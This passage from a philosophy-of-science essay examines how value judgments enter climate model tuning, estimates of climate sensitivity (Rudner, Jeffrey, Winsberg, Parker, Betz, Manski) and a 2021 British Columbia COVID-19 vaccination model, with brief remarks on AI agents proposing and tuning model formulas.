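Not every choice in this process involves a social value. The modellers gave priority to the energy balance for a scientific reason that hardly anyone would dispute, since a climate model must not drift into an ice age by itself, whatever people use it for. They chose ten-year test runs for convenience, because ten years was long enough to average out the weather and short enough to finish overnight.

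The target for sensitivity is a harder case. A model that is too sensitive could lead a government to spend too much on sea walls, while one that is not sensitive enough could leave people without protection. A team that worried more about floods than about wasted money might accept a sensitivity of 4°C more readily than one of 2°C. Nothing in Mauritsen and Roeckner's account suggests that the Hamburg team reasoned this way; they wanted to match the temperature record. If "value-laden" refers to what a choice affects, their motives don't matter, but philosophers dispute whether such effects are enough to make the science value-laden.

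Social values enter more clearly when modellers choose which regions and which kinds of weather to get right. *Value management and model pluralism in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2021) uses the term "epistemic inequality" for the risk that models will be more accurate for the places their makers care about. Its example, taken from two other philosophers, is of African countries that depend on forecasts from North America and Western Europe. If no forecasting centre in those regions gives priority to African rainfall, people in the African countries will be worse prepared for floods and droughts. In the two-setting example, a planner worried about heatwaves in cities would want a high weight on temperature, while a farmer without irrigation would want a high weight on rainfall.

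Jebeile and Crucifix list the origins of 23 CMIP5 models. Seven came from the United States and none from Africa or South America, although Brazil and South Africa contributed to the next round. The list shows who was in a position to set the priorities, but not that British models, for example, simulate Britain especially well, which Jebeile and Crucifix call only a reasonable supposition. The Hamburg team had to balance rain on tropical land, which many people depend on, against sea ice and climate sensitivity, but Mauritsen and Roeckner discuss the trade-off as a problem of physics.

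Interviews offer some evidence about motives. For *Understanding Scientists' Computational Modeling Decisions About Climate Risk Management Strategies* (2017), Mayer, Loa and colleagues interviewed eleven scientists who model the trade-offs between ways of managing climate risk, such as cutting emissions or adapting to warming. The scientists raised concerns about human welfare when they defined a model's objectives, but were more concerned with matters such as consistency when they evaluated its results. Ethical concerns may come up more often in their field than in cloud physics, because their field is closer to policy. The finding about objectives may still apply to climate model tuning, since setting objectives is the step that automated tuning leaves to people.

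### What an algorithm makes explicit

Someone has to define a score before an algorithm can minimise it. Hourdin and colleagues therefore argue that automatic methods still depend on subjective judgment about priorities, but make it more explicit by requiring modellers to express it in numbers. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) more optimistically presents automatic calibration as a way to rely less on subjective judgment. That is fair about the search for good parameter values, but modellers must decide what counts as good before the search begins. Training slides for an American model, CESM (2026), list the difficulty of defining objective targets and quantifying trade-offs among the problems of tuning by hand. Modellers who automate tuning still have this problem, and must address it before the first run.

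Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, show how much of the tuning process can be written down. They worked on ICON-A, the atmospheric part of another German climate model, and gave it a new cloud-cover formula found by machine learning. They selected 24 parameters to adjust and 11 targets, and describe this selection as the only manual step. The Nelder-Mead algorithm then ran the model with several sets of parameter values, replaced the worst set with a more promising one, and repeated. It started with two-day simulations and worked up to a full year.

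Their score divides the distance of each result outside the observed range by the width of that range, then adds up these values. The range is 231 to 242 watts per square metre for heat leaving the Earth, and 0.5 to 0.9 for the net energy balance. A result one watt per square metre outside the range therefore adds 1/11, or about 0.09, to the score for outgoing heat, and 1/0.4, or 2.5, for the balance. The score thus gives an error in the balance more than 27 times the weight of an equal error in outgoing heat, without anyone having to set that weight explicitly.

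Grundner and colleagues state another priority explicitly. If any of the last year-long runs had a net balance between 0.5 and 1 watt per square metre, they chose the best of those runs, even if its score was up to 25 per cent worse than the best overall. Anyone who thinks this gives the balance too much priority can propose 10 per cent instead. People can set this number before the computation starts, as they can with the cost ratio for donor kidneys.

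Modellers can also postpone choosing weights by using multi-objective optimisation, which treats the targets separately. *Improving the quasi-biennial oscillation via a surrogate-accelerated multi-objective optimization* (2025) applies this approach to an American climate model. Such a method can keep every setting that no other setting beats on all targets at once. It would keep both A and B and leave people to choose between them. With 11 targets, though, the list of remaining settings can become very long.

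### What remains hidden

Ten of the 11 targets in the ICON-A study are global averages, which allow errors in different places to cancel. Average rainfall should lie between 2.7 and 3.0 millimetres a day, and a model could meet this target while making one continent far too dry and another far too wet. Similarly, the new formula and tuning cut the error in cloud cover over the Southern Ocean by about 75 per cent, but added cloud over Canada and Greenland, in latitudes where the model already had too much. Adding regional targets could prevent this. Grundner and colleagues added one for the southeast Pacific, because climate models typically have too little cloud there. A government that knew the score contained no regional rainfall targets could ask for them wherever many people depend on rain.

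Automated tuning can also preserve earlier choices. In *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*, Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025) trained a fast statistical stand-in for ICON-A on a limited number of real runs. They used it to test 300,000 combinations of parameters and rule out those that disagreed with observations. They drew on an earlier team's manual tuning for their targets and inferred each parameter's range from its default value in the model's code. These are sensible starting points, but the algorithm searches only within those ranges, and whoever set the defaults may not have expected them to limit a search years later.

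The choice of which parameters to tune matters, as well as their ranges. Elsaesser, van Lier-Walqui and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning to generate a GISS ModelE calibrated physics ensemble (CPE)*, calibrated a NASA model with 45 parameters against 36 outputs. Several parameters seemed unimportant in their first set of runs, and a team short of computer time could reasonably have left them out, but many of them turned out to be necessary for finding good settings. Disagreements between satellite products also strongly affected the best values of some parameters, including the fall speed of cloud ice, so the team also had a choice of which observations to use.

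Grundner and colleagues ended each tuning stage when the score reached zero or after eight hours of computing, a rule that is easy to overlook. In the final stage the score fell only from 2.42 to 1.77, because the model could not easily combine enough cloud over the southeast Pacific with a good energy balance. A longer search might have found a different compromise. When they tuned the older version of ICON-A for comparison, they also adjusted two humidity settings by hand before the last round, which improved its score from 3.78 to 3.52. Their paper reports all of these choices, but an official who receives only a rainfall map made with the model would not see them.

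Machine learning can remove parameters that modellers used to adjust. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes a version of the ICON model in which a machine-learned component replaces the usual formulas for cloud droplets and ice. The old formulas had one parameter for how readily cloud water turns into rain and another for how fast ice crystals fall. The learned component has no equivalent of either, so a modeller can no longer correct the energy balance by making the ice crystals fall more slowly. How the model represents these processes now depends on the training data and the design of the network.

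### When an AI agent writes the formula

AI systems can now propose the formulas themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?* (Lamb, 2026), ten language models wrote new formulas for how cloud droplets merge into rain. Each model made ten attempts, with four rounds of automatic feedback. Of the 100 formulas, 19 predicted the mass of rain more accurately than the best published formula from physics. After Lamb retuned that formula to the same data, only two still beat it, both written by Claude Opus 5.5.

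The retuning shows that a comparison between formulas can easily become a comparison between tunings. The results also depended on the measure used, since a neural network from earlier research best predicted when the rain would start. Lamb tested the formulas on an isolated patch of simulated cloud and warns that their ranking could change inside a global model. Agents can also produce large programs with hard-to-find errors, so Lamb recommends independent review and automated tests, such as checking that the formula neither creates nor destroys water. Such tests would catch a broken formula, but they would not show a reviewer that the agent had chosen between two sound formulas, or which regions' rainfall would be simulated less accurately as a result.

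Language models already tune simulations in other fields. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) describes one that adjusts simulations of disease. People give it the targets, the parameters it may change and their permitted ranges, but its guesses also draw on what it learned about epidemiology in training. *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (2026) reports that an agent with written guidance from people needed less computing than a standard statistical method to tune a simulation of the universe. The researchers plan to let the agent also choose the simulation's size and resolution, which people now set.

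People could ask such an agent for every setting that scores within, say, 10 per cent of the best, with a map of the errors in each. A government that cared about rainfall in a particular region could then choose among them, though only among versions built from formulas the agent had tried. Hourdin and colleagues similarly recommended that centres publish two or more versions of a model that differ only in their tuning, and Elsaesser and colleagues submitted two automatically tuned versions of the NASA model to CMIP6.

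## Climate sensitivity: whether stating probabilities keeps values out

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Hamburg team could lower its model's sensitivity to 2.8°C by adjusting the model's clouds, but the Earth's own sensitivity can only be estimated. Scientists have been estimating it since Svante Arrhenius first tried in 1896, and they now give a range with a probability attached. Their estimate is therefore a good test of the main reply to Rudner, which is that a scientist who states a probability can leave the weighing of errors to somebody else.

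### How scientists reached the current range

In 1979 a scientific report for the US government put climate sensitivity near 3°C, with probable bounds of 1.5 and 4.5°C that it described as informed guesses at best. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range in 2013. *How do value-judgements enter model-based assessments of climate sensitivity?* (Undorf, Pulkkinen and colleagues, 2022) recounts that assessors took the range directly from climate models throughout that period.

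Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, combined evidence from the physics of processes such as cloud changes, the warming on record, and the climates of the distant past. They found a 66 per cent probability that the sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. When they varied assumptions that are hard to quantify, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. A value below 2°C is difficult to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence, and ancient climates provide the strongest case against a value above 4.5°C.

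The calculation again uses λ, the energy lost to space per degree of warming. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre, so the planet has to warm until it loses 4 watts more:

sensitivity = 4 / λ.

If λ is 1.3, the sensitivity is 3.1°C. Dividing by λ also makes high sensitivities hard to exclude. Lowering λ from 2.0 to 1.8 raises the sensitivity only from 2.0 to 2.2°C, but lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 raises the sensitivity from 4 to 5°C.

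Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence with Bayes' rule. An analyst gives each candidate value a starting probability, called a *prior*, multiplies it by how probable the evidence would be if that value were correct, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the only candidates are 2.5°C and 4°C, and the evidence is three times as probable if 2.5°C is correct. An analyst who starts with a probability of 50 per cent for 2.5°C ends with 75 per cent, while one who starts with 20 per cent ends with 43 per cent.

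### Jeffrey's reply to Rudner

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey denied Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they assign probabilities, and that decision-makers, who have their own values, judge whether a probability is high enough to act on. Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* sets out this view and the dispute that followed.

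Stating probabilities is attractive when one finding serves many people. The range from Sherwood and colleagues leaves a 34 per cent chance that the sensitivity lies outside it. If that divides evenly between the two ends, the sensitivity has a 17 per cent chance of exceeding 3.9°C. Suppose the owners of a chemical works on the coast think that failing to prepare for such a climate would be 20 times as bad as preparing unnecessarily. By the threshold rule given earlier, they should prepare if the probability is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so they do. A council planning a riverside car park thinks that failing to prepare would be only twice as bad. Its threshold is one third, so it does not prepare. Both use the same 17 per cent, and the scientists need not know either ratio. If the scientists had announced only that the sensitivity is below 3.9°C, they would in effect have decided that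 the chemical works should not prepare, which is the wrong decision given how bad its owners think being unprepared would be.

Jeffrey's defenders also accept that social values affect what scientists investigate, and so what evidence exists. They insist only that what the investigators care about should not affect how far that evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis.

### How far open choices can move a probability

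Marvel and Webb (2025), who both worked on the 2020 assessment, show in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* that reasonable analysts can reach different probabilities from the same evidence. Their main example is the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, when large ice sheets reflected more sunlight and the air held less greenhouse gas. Dividing the energy lost this way by the resulting cooling gives λ.

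Scientists disagree about both quantities. The 2020 assessment estimated that the planet was 5°C colder and received 8.43 watts per square metre less. Tierney and colleagues estimated 6.1°C and 6.8 watts the same year. An analyst must also decide whether λ is the same in a cold climate as in a warm one. Marvel and Webb describe a formula that allows for a difference. With the 2020 assessment's central estimate of 0.1 for the strength of this effect, the formula lowers λ by 0.1 × cooling / 2. Putting each pair of central estimates into the two formulas gives four answers.

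| Ice-age estimates | Is λ the same in cold and warm climates? | λ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 assessment | Yes | 8.43 / 5 = 1.69 | 2.4°C |
| 2020 assessment | No | 1.69 − 0.25 = 1.44 | 2.8°C |
| Tierney and colleagues | Yes | 6.8 / 6.1 = 1.11 | 3.6°C |
| Tierney and colleagues | No | 1.11 − 0.30 = 0.81 | 4.9°C |

Marvel and Webb also calculate the uncertainty for the simpler formula. With the 2020 assessment's estimates, the sensitivity has a 90 per cent probability of being between 1.17 and 3.69°C. With Tierney and colleagues' estimates, the range is 2.61 to 4.72°C. A sensitivity above 3.69°C therefore has a 5 per cent probability under the 2020 assessment's estimates, but 3.69°C is near the middle of the range under Tierney and colleagues'.

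The example exaggerates the doubt about the final answer, because it uses ice-age evidence alone. Marvel and Webb also warn that the estimate by Tierney and colleagues may be too cold and its uncertainty range too narrow, since it relies on a single climate model. But more evidence does not always settle which formula to use. When Marvel and Webb added the modern temperature record, the odds in favour of the formula with the correction were 1.33 to 1 using the 2020 assessment's ice-age estimates, and 0.93 to 1, slightly against it, using those by Tierney and colleagues. Neither result is strong enough to persuade an analyst who has a reason to prefer the other formula.

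So at least one of these choices is not settled by the evidence. Marvel and Webb call such decisions subjective, but nothing in their account suggests that anyone chose a colder estimate of ice age temperatures out of concern about floods. Scientists can disagree about a probability without threatening Jeffrey's view, unless social values help to determine that probability.

### Winsberg's argument from the history of models

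The philosopher Eric Winsberg, writing with Justin Biddle in 2009 and alone in 2012, argues that values still influence the probabilities. He criticizes a common way of calculating them from a group of climate models, called an *ensemble*. In its simplest version, if three of ten models have a sensitivity above 4°C, the method gives a 30 per cent probability that the real sensitivity is above 4°C.

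That figure depends on what the modellers did years earlier. Perhaps one team decided to improve its forecasts of surface temperature before its forecasts of rain, so it added one process to the model ahead of another. Each addition limits what will work later. Had the team chosen differently, its model might now have a sensitivity of 3.9°C instead of 4.1°C, and the ensemble would give 20 per cent. Winsberg holds that many such choices were unforced and that social values settled them. A team may have thought one kind of error worse than another, or given priority to predicting what mattered more to society, such as droughts.

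Jeffrey's defenders have a good answer when the effect of a choice is known, because the stated probability can account for it. Suppose a clinic uses a test that detects every case of a disease but also flags 10 per cent of healthy people, because its designers were especially worried about missing a case. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, the test flags all 50, along with 95 of the 950 healthy people, so a flagged patient has a 50/145, or 34 per cent, chance of being ill. A doctor who knows the error rate can calculate this probability correctly even though the designers' values affected the test.

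Winsberg replies that nobody can make this correction for a climate model, because it would require knowing how every choice in every model affected the result. Many of the people who made those choices no longer work on the models, the effect of one choice depends on the others, and a specialist in radiation may know little about sea ice. The probability therefore still partly reflects the priorities behind those choices.

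Part of the Hamburg model's history is known. The Hamburg team had a scientific reason for not submitting its version with a sensitivity of 7°C, but that version would have given the ensemble another model above 4°C. Undorf and colleagues point out that a group's decision not to publish a version with very high sensitivity directly changes any estimate that counts all models equally. Someone who counts the models without knowing about such decisions may treat their agreement as more independent than it is.

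### Parker's two objections

Parker accepts that many modelling choices have no decisive scientific reason, but doubts that social values usually decide them. Scientists may add a process to their model because they already have the computer code, because they know that process best, or because a leading group has added it and their own model would look dated without it. Winsberg has not shown that social values settled many particular choices, and says that the reasons for most choices are now hidden. He relies instead on the claim that a choice with no decisive scientific reason must be either arbitrary or based on values, but convenience is a common third possibility.

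This objection is strong against a claim about motives but weaker against a claim about effects. A team that picks a cloud formula because the code was already available may still make the model's rainfall estimates for a farming region less accurate.

Parker also objects to Winsberg's focus on exact probabilities, because scientists do not understand the climate well enough to justify a probability of 0.38 over 0.37 or 0.39. IPCC authors often use broader categories, in which "unlikely" means a probability from 0 to 33 per cent, "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66, and "likely" means 66 to 100. If a different history of modelling had produced 20 per cent instead of 30, the category would still be "unlikely", so any values that shaped that history would not have changed what the reader was told.

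In practice, the IPCC's experts have already given less weight to exact figures. For its 2007 report, they judged it likely that warming this century would fall between 40 per cent below the models' average and 60 per cent above it. For an average of 3°C, that means 1.8 to 4.8°C. The IPCC's range was often wider than the 90 per cent probability ranges from individual ensemble studies, even though "likely" means a probability of only at least 66 per cent.

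Even on a coarse scale, a change from 40 to 30 per cent would move a result from "about as likely as not" to "unlikely", and a reader might act on the difference. Parker claims only that broad categories reduce the influence of values, and this seems right. But they also conceal differences that some readers need. "Unlikely" is useless to the chemical works with its threshold of 5 per cent, because it covers everything from no risk to one chance in three.

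### Whether modellers could weigh the consequences

Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller, raised another difficulty for Winsberg at a Rotman Institute conference, which a post on the institute's site reconstructs. Cyclones in a climate model emerge from many small processes, so modellers cannot trace how one low-level choice will change them, let alone how that will affect people. If modellers cannot foresee the consequences, they can hardly have a duty to weigh them.

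Winsberg's argument and Schmidt's rest on the same fact, that nobody can trace the effects of a choice through the whole model. Winsberg infers that nobody can correct for old priorities. But if the effects are that hard to trace, a team that wanted to guard against underestimating floods would also have had trouble doing so. Its values may have influenced the result without pushing it in the direction the team intended. That influence is weaker than bias, but it would not satisfy a critic who wanted the numbers to be free of any influence from values.

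The opacity has limits, though, because the Hamburg team could estimate overnight how each cloud change affected sensitivity. Modellers who can make such estimates can also consider who would be harmed if they were wrong.

Cassini (2021), in *Simulation models and probabilities*, defends Jeffrey's side more directly, arguing that social values have a negligible influence on the probabilities and that the opacity of simulations does not rule out Bayesian methods. The ice-age example is compatible with this, because it shows that open choices can have a large influence but not how many of them social values decided. To refute Cassini, a critic would have to find choices that scientists made for social reasons and measure how much each changed the probability. Nobody in this dispute has done that for climate sensitivity.

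### Value judgments at each step of an assessment

Undorf and colleagues took on part of that task. They divided an assessment based on climate models into five steps, collected 13 examples of choices from the scientific literature, and asked which values could be relevant to each choice. They found potentially relevant values at every step.

| Step | Example of a choice | A value question it raises |
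|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Study one global average or regional differences | Should the results highlight which countries suffer most? |
| Building models | Which observations to match in tuning | Whose needs should the model serve best? |
| Deriving each model's sensitivity | Extrapolate from 150 simulated years or run the model much longer | How much does the distant future matter? |
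| Combining the models | How much natural variation to allow for | Is a range that is too narrow worse than one that is too wide? |
| Publishing | Whether to show unlikely extremes | Is causing undue alarm worse than leaving people unprepared? |

The third step is the least obvious. A model's oceans take so long to settle that scientists usually simulate 150 years and extrapolate, which generally gives a lower sensitivity estimate than a full run. Full runs need far more computing, so the choice has a practical reason and Parker's first objection applies. Yet the method also suits readers who care about the next century or two better than those who care about the more distant future.

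Undorf and colleagues think that social values have more influence near the beginning and end of the process, where people can foresee the consequences, than in model building. One example near the end is the scrutiny of published results. When a scientist published a very low estimate of sensitivity in 2007, others quickly examined it and found flaws in the method. Extreme results matter most to policy, so it is reasonable to check them most strictly. But if scientists routinely check surprising results more strictly than expected ones, the published estimates will cluster more closely than they should.

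The newer method also requires such choices. A team that combines several kinds of evidence must select papers from a literature too large for anyone to read in full and decide how much weight to give each one, perhaps partly based on the author's reputation. Testing alternative assumptions helps, as it did in the 2020 assessment, but the team still has to choose which ones to test.

The study shows where values could enter, but not whether a particular team acted on them or whether they changed the answer by a tenth of a degree or a whole degree. The IPCC agrees with Undorf and colleagues on the general point. Majszak quotes its 2021 report as stating that "social values are implicit in many choices" in climate science. Majszak's distinction between values and tacit knowledge or intuition makes value judgments harder to count, since an outsider may not be able to tell which of these settled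 a choice.

### Uncertainty about the probability itself

Rudner and Douglas answer Jeffrey more simply, without relying on the history of climate models. A scientist who reports a probability of 17 per cent has decided that the figure is accurate enough to report. It might be wrong, and how much checking it needs depends on what would happen if it were. Deciding when to accept a probability therefore raises the same problem as deciding when to accept a hypothesis.

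Jeffrey could respond that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which the person's bets would reveal, so there is nothing further to accept. This response works better for one person than for an assessment by dozens of scientists, who have no single degree of belief and have to agree on what to publish.

Parker finds that experts sometimes publish probabilities they would not fully stand behind. One large ensemble study advised users to rely on its results only between the 10 and 90 per cent levels, even though its report acknowledged leaving out significant sources of uncertainty. A reader who takes such figures at face value may prepare for too narrow a range of climates. Some climate scientists object to publishing them partly for this reason, so they do consider the harm an inaccurate probability could cause.

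*Making Uncertainties Explicit* says that Jeffrey's ideal is within reach when choices of method add little uncertainty about the probability itself, and when neither scientists nor decision-makers are likely to manipulate or misunderstand that probability. The paper argues that climate science does not meet these conditions. Next-day rain forecasts come closer. A forecaster makes hundreds of them a year, and anyone can check whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance. Nobody can check probabilities for climate sensitivity this way, because there is only one Earth and its atmospheric carbon dioxide has not yet doubled.

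### Hedging until the claim is safe

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal without relying on exact probabilities. If a claim is too uncertain to assert without weighing how bad an error would be, scientists can weaken it until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They can replace a single number with a range, a range with an order of magnitude, or an unconditional prediction with one that depends on stated assumptions. Betz offers the IPCC's practice as an example. *Values Bias and Replicability*, a later defence of the ideal, uses the same strategy to avoid value-laden choices of method.

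Climate sensitivity shows how stating probabilities would keep values out. "The sensitivity is 3°C" is open to doubt. "It is probably between 2.6 and 3.9°C" is safer, and "it is between 1 and 6°C" is safer still. With enough hedging, the claim becomes as secure as those people rely on every day without asking what would happen if they were wrong. Anyone who argues that even the last claim involves a value judgment, because it might be false, has to say the same about the claim that the Earth is round.

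Undorf and colleagues note that hardly any sensitivity above zero is strictly impossible, so a scientist who hedged far enough to avoid value judgments would tell a government almost nothing. Hedging less requires deciding how much doubt is reasonable, and the people who would suffer from an error may want a stricter standard than the people who would pay for precautions.

*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues against Betz that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. The IPCC's terms for probabilities illustrate the problem. In 2013 it called a sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely", which on its scale allows a probability of up to 10 per cent. Undorf and colleagues cite a climate scientist's complaint that such phrases encourage policymakers to ignore the possibility. Few towns would ignore a one-in-ten chance that their dam would fail. The IPCC's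 claim was properly hedged, but readers had to look up the scale to see how much risk it left open.

### Reporting the range that the data allow

The economist Charles Manski has developed a more mathematical way of claiming less, called *partial identification*. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes this method, in which researchers work out what the data and well-supported assumptions establish by themselves. The result is usually a range.

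Suppose a council wants to know what share of its 1,000 homes flooded last winter. It hears from 800 households, of which 400 were flooded. If none of the other 200 were flooded, the share is 400/1,000, or 40 per cent. If all of them were, it is 60 per cent. From the data alone, the council can conclude that the share is between 40 and 60 per cent, however it feels about floods. To narrow that range, someone has to add an assumption. If the missing households were flooded at least as often as the others, the range is 50 to 60 per cent. If they were flooded exactly as often, the share is 50 per cent.

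Anyone who rejects an assumption can go back to the wider range. Manski expects broad agreement on weak assumptions and disputes over strong ones. Researchers still prefer exact answers, because other scientists reward striking findings and the public wants simple recommendations. Manski calls the result "incredible certitude".

A range may not settle the decision, however. Suppose a council knows only that 40 to 60 per cent of homes flooded last winter, and expects the same share to flood again without defences. Defences would cost £5.5 million and prevent damage of £10 million multiplied by that share. At 40 per cent, they would prevent £4 million of damage, so building them would waste £1.5 million. At 60 per cent, they would prevent £6 million, so not building them would waste £0.5 million. The council should build if it wants to limit its largest possible bill, which is £5.5 million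 with defences and £6 million without, but not if it wants to limit its largest possible waste, which is £1.5 million with defences and £0.5 million without.

The two councils differ over what kind of bad outcome to avoid, and neither is mistaken about the facts. Reporting the range leaves that decision to them. A report that gave only the 50 per cent figure would have favoured doing nothing, because the expected damage of £5 million is less than the cost of the defences. The council would not have learned that this result depended on 200 households nobody had heard from.

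The method still relies on somebody's judgment that an assumption is well supported. It also assumes that the measure is settled. If the council has not decided whether a wet cellar counts as a flooded home, the range of 40 to 60 per cent will not reflect that disagreement.

### An AI system asked only for a probability

None of these philosophers had AI systems in mind, but a government could apply Jeffrey's reply by telling an AI system to give probabilities and never verdicts. This would be an improvement, because a system that answers "no" when asked whether the sensitivity exceeds 3.9°C has applied a probability threshold that the owners of the chemical works never chose, whereas an answer of "17 per cent" lets them apply their own.

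The instruction would not settle which ice-age estimates the system should use. That choice alone could raise the probability of a sensitivity above 3.69°C from 5 per cent to several times that figure. Marvel and Webb recommend that the organisers of future human assessments decide such matters beforehand, by specifying the formula, or a list of formulas with a starting weight for each, and how to combine conflicting studies. Experts would then express their judgment only through priors on the quantities in the formulas. People could give an AI system the same instructions and also ask for a separate answer under each formula.

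If Winsberg is right, such instructions will miss some of the choices. Which prior a language model treats as reasonable depends on text that many people wrote for many purposes, and on training decisions that its users did not make. The model may be no better than a climate scientist at describing how a different history would have changed its answer. Even if it listed the datasets it used, it could leave out influences it cannot identify.

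Parker's objections suggest a more hopeful reading. The system may have chosen a dataset because it was the easiest to download, not because of a social priority, and the choice may not change the answer if the category is broad. Users can test whether it does by asking several systems separately. If the answers range from 20 to 30 per cent, "unlikely" describes them all, but if they range from 5 to 45 per cent, no single figure deserves much trust. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since systems trained on similar text may share a default.

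The conditions in *Making Uncertainties Explicit* also determine which questions a bare probability is good enough for. The system that places donor kidneys makes many predictions whose outcomes people soon learn, so they can check and correct its probabilities. Users can't check a probability about climate sensitivity this way, so they can judge it only by the reasoning behind it.

For such questions, Betz and Manski would let the system answer with a range and name the assumptions that would narrow it. If a user demands a single number, the system instead has to choose one dataset and one formula, or average over several, and the user can't tell from the number which it did.

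## A COVID-19 vaccination model: what to leave out and who decides

The risk from a disease or a vaccine varies from person to person, unlike climate sensitivity, which is one number for the whole planet. Anyone who models that risk has to decide which differences between people to include, and leaving any of them out is an idealization.

In spring 2021 the Canadian province of British Columbia stopped giving front-line workers the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine because of a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder. The province had recently received 246,700 doses, enough to give every unvaccinated front-line worker a first dose. Stopping meant that these workers had to wait for an mRNA vaccine, and it was unclear how soon one would be available. In *Vaccination of Front-Line Workers with the AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine*, Adibi, Mozafarihashjin and Sadatsafavi (2021) compared using the AstraZeneca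 doses with waiting. They built a model to estimate total deaths in the province and the risk of death for one person who had to choose.

In the model, between 15 April and 1 October, immediate vaccination would prevent about 120 deaths from COVID-19 in the province and cause an expected 0.67 deaths from clotting. The risks were closer for individuals. For people aged 30 to 69, waiting was 3.5 to 4.5 times as risky as immediate vaccination where the virus was spreading quickly, and 1.8 to 3.4 times as risky where it was spreading more slowly. For people under 30, immediate vaccination was riskier in both places.

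*Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model* (Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues, 2021) examines the choices behind these figures. The four researchers, including Adibi, stress that the model is no more value-laden than others of its kind.

### Which people the model treated as alike

The model distinguished people by age, sex and whether they were front-line workers, but not by race, income, postal code, occupation or household size. So the province could use it to compare vaccinating front-line workers now or later, but not to test whether to begin with crowded households or poor neighbourhoods. If such a policy would have saved more lives, the people in those households and neighbourhoods lost the most from not having it.

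"Front-line worker" is a broad category, which the model represented by the number of contacts people have at work. Simon Fraser University lists teachers, taxi drivers, farm workers and police officers among the "essential workers" whom a vaccination programme might put first. The model did not include occupation, so nobody could use it to test whether taxi drivers should be vaccinated before teachers.

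The individual comparison used average infection rates for each age group, which can hide large differences within a group. In an invented example, half of a group of 45-year-olds work from home and the other half drive buses. The example assumes that one in 2,000 of those who catch the virus dies, and that the AstraZeneca vaccine gives complete protection but kills 4 people in a million.

| Group | Chance of infection while waiting | Deaths per million if they wait | Deaths per million if vaccinated now | Safer choice |
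|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home workers | 0.2% | 1 | 4 | Wait |
| Bus drivers | 3.8% | 19 | 4 | Vaccinate now |
| Average of both | 2% | 10 | 4 | Vaccinate now |

The average is correct, but advice based on it is wrong for half the group. It also doesn't show that vaccinating only the drivers would bring deaths down to 2.5 per million, lower than vaccinating everyone, as long as the home workers do not infect other people. If they do, vaccinating them might save more lives overall while raising their own risk. Some people think everyone has a duty to accept such a small risk, and others think vaccination is a personal choice. Harvard and colleagues suggest that modellers who care most about the total number of lives saved may be less likely to include details that could make some people hesitate. They offer this as a hypothesis, though health economists have told interviewers that they left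 age and sex out of models to prevent discrimination.

Missing data can also explain an omission. If the province had no good figures on infections by race, the modellers could hardly have produced a reliable breakdown. But they could have used poorer figures, used figures from elsewhere, or declined to build a model without one. Harvard and colleagues argue that choosing among these options requires social and ethical values, since each affects the people left out differently.

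### Which harms the model counted

The model covered infections, hospital admissions, deaths, Long COVID and the clotting disorder in the province. It left out costs, so a health ministry could not use it to compare the vaccination programme with other ways of spending the money. It also left out the vaccine's non-fatal side effects, such as heavy menstrual bleeding, which appeared to be more common with AstraZeneca. That omission made immediate vaccination look better, and women were most likely to care about it.

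The individual comparison considered only the risk of death, so people who feared months of illness more than a tiny chance of dying could not use it to weigh Long COVID against the vaccine's side effects. Including Long COVID would have strengthened the case for immediate vaccination, so the omissions did not all favour one side.

Adibi and colleagues concluded that the benefits of continuing "far outweigh the risk". Harvard and colleagues call this a *mixed claim*, an empirical claim that contains a value judgment, because "benefits" could mean deaths prevented or quality of life gained. Deciding what counts as "far" also takes judgment. Where the virus was spreading slowly, waiting was riskier for everyone from 30 to 69, but the conclusion for those areas covers only people over 40. Perhaps the researchers did not consider a ratio near 1.8 large enough to count as "far".

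A later dispute about vaccinating children centred on similar questions. *Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice* argues that the main problem was uncertainty about which benefits to consider, and for whom, rather than disagreement among scientists. Britain's vaccine advisers looked at the medical benefits and risks to the children, while the government also considered disruption to schools.

### Which risks the model tried out

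The modellers also had to choose values for uncertain quantities. European regulators estimated that one vaccinated person in 153,000 would develop the clotting disorder and that 21 per cent of those would die, which comes to 1.4 deaths per million people vaccinated. Canada's advisory committee estimated one in 100,000 and 40 per cent, or 4 deaths per million. Adibi and colleagues ran the individual comparison with both sets of estimates, but gave no result for a rate of one in 50,000.

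Harvard and colleagues suggest a *threshold analysis*, which finds the value at which the better choice changes. For the province, 120 / 0.67 is about 180, so clotting deaths would have to be about 180 times as common to cancel out the COVID-19 deaths prevented. The choice between the European and Canadian estimates could not affect the province's policy. It could matter to someone for whom waiting was only 1.8 times as risky as getting vaccinated, because doubling the clotting risk might make waiting safer.

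The model assumed a growing epidemic, which mattered more in some places than others. The *reproduction number* is the average number of people each infected person infects, and the lowest value in the model was 1.15. In the north of the province, officials estimated it at between 0.93 and 1.02. Over ten rounds of infection, if nothing else changes, 100 new cases grow to about 400 at a value of 1.15 but shrink to about 60 at 0.95. A northerner who worked from home could therefore have had good reason to wait, but the model had no result for those conditions.

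### True statements from an inadequate model

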